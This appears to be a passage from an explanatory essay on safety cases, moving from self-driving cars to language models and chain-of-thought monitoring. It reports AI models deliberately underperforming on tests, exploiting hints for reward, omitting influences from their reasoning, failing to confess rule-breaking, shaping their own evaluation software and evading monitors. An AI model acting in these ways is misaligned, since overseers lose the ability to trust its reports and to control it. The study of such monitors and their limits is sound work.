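n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

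A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a single death. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to match that rate.

Real fleets have crashes, which increases the distance required. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, a developer needs to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that developers also need other methods.

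Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths, but Waymo's record on more frequent events is much stronger. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

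That comparison uses police records of crashes by human drivers and crash reports that Waymo has to file with the US road safety regulator, so it doesn't depend on any software's description of its own driving. It covers only injuries, so it would leave out a car that forced someone to jump back onto the kerb unhurt, and it isn't evidence about another company's car.

### Two lines of evidence with one flaw

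The rebuilt argument supports G1 with street records and track trials, which a developer may want to combine. Suppose each line of evidence has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, meaning that it would look favourable even if the car did not yield. If the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent.

D3 describes a flaw that would affect both, because both use a definition that leaves out people who cross between parked cars. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a common flaw like this makes both lines unsound. Each line's total is still 5 per cent, so the chance q that it is unsound for some separate reason, when there is no common flaw, satisfies

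0.02 + 0.98 × q = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.031

Both lines are unsound if the common flaw is present, or if it is absent and each has its own fault:

0.02 + 0.98 × q² ≈ 0.021

The result is about 2.1 per cent, more than eight times the figure for independent lines, and nearly all of it comes from the common flaw. Adding a third line with the same weakness would lower it only to 2.0 per cent, whereas adding one that was also unsound 5 per cent of the time, but for wholly unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative, and a real developer would struggle to justify a figure as exact as 2 per cent. The arithmetic still shows that paying an outsider to write a separate definition of a pedestrian for the track trials would do more good than running another thousand trials with the present one.

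The parked van in D2 can make the driving model and the radar brake fail together in the same way. Zhao and colleagues consider it an open problem to work out how reliable each of two such channels must be, because a hard case is likely to make both fail.

### The place left for the traces

The developer can still use the traces to look for hazards. If 12 of them describe a person pushing a bicycle as a parked bicycle, the engineers can run track trials with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The results would go into Sn2, and the traces would stay in the hazard log as the reason for the trials. If a trace reveals a failure to yield and the video confirms it, that failure would become a defeater for G2.

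Comparing the text with the path could also provide a warning in the car. In *Drive the Thoughts*, the best monitor that did this flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised 18 false alarms. A simple monitor that ignored the text and raised an alarm whenever another road user was within two seconds' reach flagged 4 and raised 33 false alarms. The paper calls the simple monitor a reference point, and a better one that also ignored the text might do as well as the text-and-path monitor. The tests used only recorded plans, so nobody yet knows whether a car that acted on the alarms would be safer. For now, the developer should use the alarms to select drives for review, not to support G1.

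A claim that the traces are useful to people can have its own goal. Zhao and colleagues treat interpretability as separate from reliability and measure it by how often an explanation agrees with a human's, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. A high score would support a claim that people find the explanations sensible, but it would not change the 0.1 per cent in G1.

An assessor can check that the traces are in the right place by deleting them from the argument. In the original version, this removes all support for G2, G3 and G5, and G4 still rests on the model's answers to the engineers' questions. In the rebuilt version, every number under G1 remains.

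### When to renew the evidence

A3 is the assumption most likely to fail. Lorenzo Strigini pointed out on a system safety mailing list that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Zhao and colleagues make the same point about software updates and new environments, and recommend monitoring such assumptions while the system operates. The developer should therefore list in advance the changes that will make evidence out of date.

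| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retraining, however small | Street encounters, track trials and any test of how the text influences the path |
| A new camera or camera position | Street encounters and track trials |
| A new city, a new season or a higher speed limit | Street encounters in the new conditions, and track trials at the new speed |
| A new definition of an encounter | Labels for the stored scans, and then the count of failures |
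| New settings for the radar brake | Track trials with the cameras covered |
| A new judge in the text-and-path monitor | The monitor's rates of missed and false alarms |

Retraining is the hardest of these to manage because it happens often. Suppose the developer has 2,900 clean encounters from the old model and 100 from the new one. Together they seem to support 0.1 per cent, but the new model's own record supports only 3 per cent. To count the old encounters, the developer has to show that the new model is at least as good in the same situations, for example by running both through the same simulated crossings. If the developer retrains every week and the test cars meet 200 pedestrians a week, no version will reach 3,000 encounters before it is replaced.

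Waymo pools miles from many software releases to measure its service's overall effect on crashes, and separately assesses each new release through its safety case before the release carries passengers. The likelihood ratio of 3.6 also doesn't carry over to a new model. It came from Alpamayo 1.5, so a developer who uses NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super needs new pairs.

A failure in service also requires new evidence. With one failure in 3,000 encounters, the 95 per cent bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent, and the developer needs about 4,750 encounters in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1 per cent. If the engineers retrain the model to fix the fault, the count restarts at zero for the new version.

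## Safety cases for general-purpose language models

The developer of a driving model can settle a dispute about whether it missed a pedestrian by sending someone to the crossing to count. Many claims about language models can't be checked this way. Suppose a bank uses a language model to maintain its payment software, and the developer claims that the model never deliberately inserts a security flaw. Programmers can find a flaw by inspecting the code, but they can't tell from the code whether it was deliberate, because human programmers make the same mistakes by accident.

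Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that evaluators of AI systems often have no stable ground truth and instead infer safety from a comparison, for example that the system is no worse than what it replaces. The bank could claim that the model introduces no more serious flaws per thousand changes than its own staff do. It could test that claim without assessing the model's intentions, but the claim may be too weak, because a model with a harmful aim could write clean code during the tests and act on that aim later. Developers therefore also look for evidence of what the model is trying to do, and the model's own reasoning is the easiest such evidence to read.

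OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core part of the company's safety cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

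### "The reasoning shows no harmful intent"

Suppose the developer searches 10,000 reasoning traces from the bank and finds no plan to insert a flaw. The result supports the claim about intentions only if a model with such a plan would have written it down. If the developer's only reason to believe this is the model's apparent honesty in the same traces, the argument is epistemically circular.

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, accepts that the absence of a thought from the text is weak evidence that the model lacks it, and proposes an argument that needs less. It rests on two claims:

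- Without written reasoning, the model can't carry out the dangerous task.
- If the model does write the reasoning that the task requires, a monitor will detect it.

Neither of Schulz's two claims requires the reasoning to be complete or wholly accurate. The model at the bank could leave half of what influenced its code out of its reasoning, as long as it couldn't plan a working sabotage without writing the plan where the monitor would catch it. If a developer proves both claims, they have shown that the model can't act on a harmful intent by this route without being noticed. A safety case that concludes the model has no harmful intent goes beyond that evidence.

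Both claims need evidence from outside the traces. To test the first, the developer gives the model the dangerous task without letting it reason in writing and records how far it gets. The result overstates what the model can do without written reasoning if the model works through the steps in its answer, and understates it if the developer fails to draw out the model's best performance.

An argument from inability can also become circular. A model that deliberately did badly on the test would appear incapable, so the result is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying. If the developer believes it was trying because the traces show no intention to fail, the argument again depends on the traces. Additional training on the task is a better safeguard. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires a developer who argues from inability to show that the model still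 fails after training aimed at success, and that this training reliably brings out the ability in question.

To support the claim about the monitor, the developer needs examples of reasoning already known to be dangerous. The developer can write some and count how many the monitor misses. If the monitor is a language model related to the one it monitors, the two may share errors, so people have to establish which examples are dangerous.

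### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, so they use hint experiments to introduce a reason themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. Among the cases in which the model switched to that answer, they count how often its reasoning mentions the cue. This gives them a partial ground truth, because they know what they changed.

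The method predates today's reasoning models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased models towards particular answers, for instance by arranging the worked examples so the correct option was always (A). The cues changed the models' answers, but the written explanations almost never mentioned the cues.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models disclose the hints they use. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so an assessor can't treat length as a sign that an explanation is complete. Training that rewarded correct outcomes raised these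 rates modestly before they levelled off. When a model learned during training to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints added text saying that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that it appeared in a tag containing the answer key, that the automatic grader expected it, or that someone had obtained it by breaking into a database. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the runs with these five hints.

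Young scored the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search accepted any trace with a matching phrase, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

| Hint | Runs in which the answer changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment (%) | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
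| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Answer-key tag | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader's expectation | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Stolen answer | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The gap for the professor's opinion is 43 percentage points on the same traces. A mention of the professor is easy to detect, but a model can mention the professor without admitting that the opinion decided its answer. The choice of scoring method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by Claude's judgment and first by the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks third and ninth, although Young describes the rankings as stable. No person labelled the traces to settle the difference, so a developer who picks a model for its faithfulness should have people score a sample first.

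Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a small change to a prompt can alter an answer for reasons unrelated to its content. Putting the target answer in position (A), with no added text, led the model to switch to it in 186 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier answer" hint also happened by chance, the hint didn't cause them and the reasoning was accurate in omitting it. The reasoning would then have mentioned the hint in about 50 per cent of the remaining 464 switches, up from 35.5 per cent of all 650. Repeated runs without hints would show how large this correction should be.

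DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's study, against 39 per cent in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. An experiment by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A model therefore has no single faithfulness rate that a developer could cite in a safety case.

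The rates do give a rough idea of what a clean trace is worth. Suppose the reasoning never mentions a hint that had no influence. Then the absence of a mention favours "no influence" with

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − share of influences acknowledged)

If a model acknowledges the hints it uses 25 per cent of the time, a clean trace has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The ratio is about 10 for the best model in Young's study, which acknowledged 89.9 per cent, and 1.02 for a model that learned to exploit hints and mentioned them 2 per cent of the time. In the last case, a clean trace provides almost no evidence that the model didn't use a hint. These ratios are for planted hints, and nobody has measured the equivalent for harmful intentions. As with successive driving plans, the developer also can't multiply the ratios over 10,000 traces.

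A developer who sees only a model's final answers would miss most of its acknowledgments of hints. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked for exactly one answer to a multiple-choice question, and a short reply would not normally discuss a hint.

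### Reasoning that the model needs

Defenders of reasoning-based monitoring have a good argument that these results may not extend to hard tasks. A model that finds the answer in a tag can copy it without working anything out, so it doesn't need the reasoning it writes next to the answer. On a hard task, it may have to write out its reasoning to get the answer, just as someone who can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their head has to work on paper. The paper then shows how they got the result, though not necessarily why they wanted it.

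Schulz draws on 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its result from reasoning that it does not need and may have produced afterwards. Schulz concludes from their experiments that current models report their steps faithfully when they need the text, though future models might not. Schulz's argument therefore begins with a test of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

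There is also evidence that reading a model's reasoning catches real misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, also from OpenAI, describes it as effective for detecting misbehaviour in today's models but possibly fragile under different training or further scaling. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from several leading laboratories. They acknowledge that the method misses some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

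The reply is a convincing reason to use the traces as leads, but it doesn't fix the argument based on 10,000 clean traces. To fix that argument, the developer has to show that the particular sabotage is too hard to plan without writing, and know how often the monitor misses a written plan. Even a complete plan might omit the motive, because the model needs the steps to do the work but may not need to restate the purpose.

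### "The model reports its own faults truthfully"

OpenAI has also trained a model to report its own faults, using a method described in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After its ordinary answer, the model is asked for a confession, an account of whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming task therefore loses no reward by confessing. The method works as long as reporting a fault is an easier way to earn the confession reward than hiding it convincingly.

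The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on new situations involving invented facts, broken instructions, covert misconduct and exploitation of the scoring system. When its answer contained a fault, the model often confessed to it, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

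That figure is the share of all cases in which the model both misbehaved and failed to report it. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it left about 9 per cent of its faults unreported, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it left 44 per cent unreported. A safety case that relies on confessions should therefore report the share of faults that go unreported, separately for each kind of fault that matters.

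Tests of whether a model confesses its faults are not circular as long as something other than the confession establishes the fault. Suppose a developer gives the model a task that it can finish only by skipping a required security check, and a log records whether the check ran. The developer can then compare the confession with the log. The argument becomes circular if the developer concludes that the model committed no faults in 10,000 ordinary tasks because it confessed to none, since a model that hid every fault would give the same result.

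Training needs the same scrutiny. If another language model scores the confessions for honesty, it can reward the disclosure of a fault only if it can recognise that fault. If neither model detects a fault, a confession that reports none receives the full score.

No training can make a model confess to a fault it doesn't know about, even if the model is perfectly honest. If it believes that its password check is secure, it has nothing to confess, and the same problem arises with the missed pedestrian. Confessions are therefore most useful for faults that leave some sign the model can recognise, such as a skipped test or an ignored instruction. Programmers can use such a confession to decide where to look, and what they find can go into the safety case.

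### "A trusted model vouches for itself or its successor"

Clymer and colleagues group safety arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues call the last kind deference, and expect developers to need it only when systems become too complex for people to assess directly.

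A deference argument requires that AI advisers be able to judge the safety of AI systems at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and that they consistently report those judgments honestly. Clymer and colleagues compare this with the way regulators rely on human experts. They also say that a trustworthiness argument must first establish the adviser's credibility, so the assessor still has to determine whether a model can be trusted, in this case the adviser.

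A model's statement that it is safe adds no support to its safety case, because an unsafe model could produce the same statement. A model's assessment of its successor can be better evidence. Suppose people test Model A thoroughly and then use it to examine Model B. The human tests support A's reliability, and A's audit supports the safety case for B, so the reasoning is not circular. It becomes circular if A's safety case also cites an audit by B, for instance because the developer used the newer, more capable model to recheck the older one. A program that checked each safety case separately would not detect this.

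Doubt also builds up when each model in a chain approves its successor. Suppose each approval has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and one wrong approval makes every later one unreliable. If the errors are independent, the chance that five approvals in a row are all right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Fresh human tests of each generation would prevent this buildup.

The developer can measure how strong a piece of evidence the adviser model's approval is by having it assess a mix of sound models and models trained to have known faults. If the adviser approves 95 per cent of the sound models and 20 per cent of the faulty ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. But if the adviser learned from the same data as its successor and approves 90 per cent of models with a certain shared fault, the ratio for that fault is 1.06. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones,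 so the measured ratio is probably too high.

A harder problem remains when no one can check the adviser's answers. An adviser might have an excellent record on questions people could later answer, but developers would want its help most on questions people couldn't. Using the record to justify trust in those cases means generalising from easier cases to harder ones. This isn't circular, but the safety case should state the generalisation as an assumption.

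### Models that help to evaluate themselves

A model can also be a source of evidence about itself without anyone asking for its opinion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, discloses that staff used the model extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The card warns that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it. That month, OpenAI announced that its team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and diagnose its test results.

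Both disclosures show that the model helped produce the evidence, though neither shows that a result was wrong. A safety case might cite a table of scores from an automatic test. Part of that table depends on the model's judgment if the model rewrote the scoring program or decided which failed runs were technical errors, even though the scores look independent of the model's account of itself.

This circularity matters even if the model has no harmful aim. A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring. Suppose a bug makes the test program cut off the model's longer answers, so the model fails tasks it could have completed. If the same model checks the program and overlooks the bug, the developer relies on it for both the low score and the assurance that the test works.

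The developer can fix this circularity by having someone else redo the parts that the model touched. The developer can keep the raw outputs, list every change the model made to the test software, and ask people who didn't use the model for that work to rescore a random sample. The developer can also run a known, older model through the software before and after the changes. If the older model's score differs, the changes did more than fix a crash.

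Tests by an outside body, such as AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, are a stronger check if that body runs its own software. An assessor should still ask whether the outside testers used the same model, or a closely related one, to write their tests or read the results. Using one frontier AI agent to review another is already typical, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out.

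Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for frontier AI because they tend to justify a system after the developer has built it. By contrast, they argue, an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because test flights didn't crash. Applied to self-evaluation, this means deciding before training which parts of the test software the new model may not edit. That rule is much harder to adopt in the final weeks, when the deadline is close and the model is already available.

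### Visible reasoning at the end of 2026

Schulz's argument depends on models needing to write to do difficult work, and that need is shrinking. AISI measured it with mathematics problems. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its working, solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes or less.

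The increase means that a developer can no longer assume a task of 40 minutes' difficulty would leave a written trail, though it doesn't show that Astra does that much secret planning in ordinary use. The developer of the bank's model would have to measure the limit using sabotage tasks, because a model may be better at unwritten mathematics than at unwritten planning across several files of code.

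Astra's reasoning had already caused concern. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper, which asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

In November, OpenAI published a study of what drives the change. It tracked how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the content of that reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes added to the effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that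 models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all leading laboratories to publish their figures.

A safety case that cited only OpenAI's March paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, would now be out of date. The paper presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. By December, AISI's tests showed that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

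Recent models have also escaped monitoring in simulated tests more often than earlier ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

The bank still benefits from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because programmers can investigate any plan it finds. The developer can also still use Schulz's argument for a task that the model demonstrably can't do without writing out its reasoning. But both of the argument's claims need new measurements for every release, and the developer should decide in advance what to do when the model passes the test of working without written reasoning. The argument then no longer covers the task, even if the traces show nothing suspicious, and the bank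 needs a control that doesn't depend on them, such as a human review of every change to the payment code.
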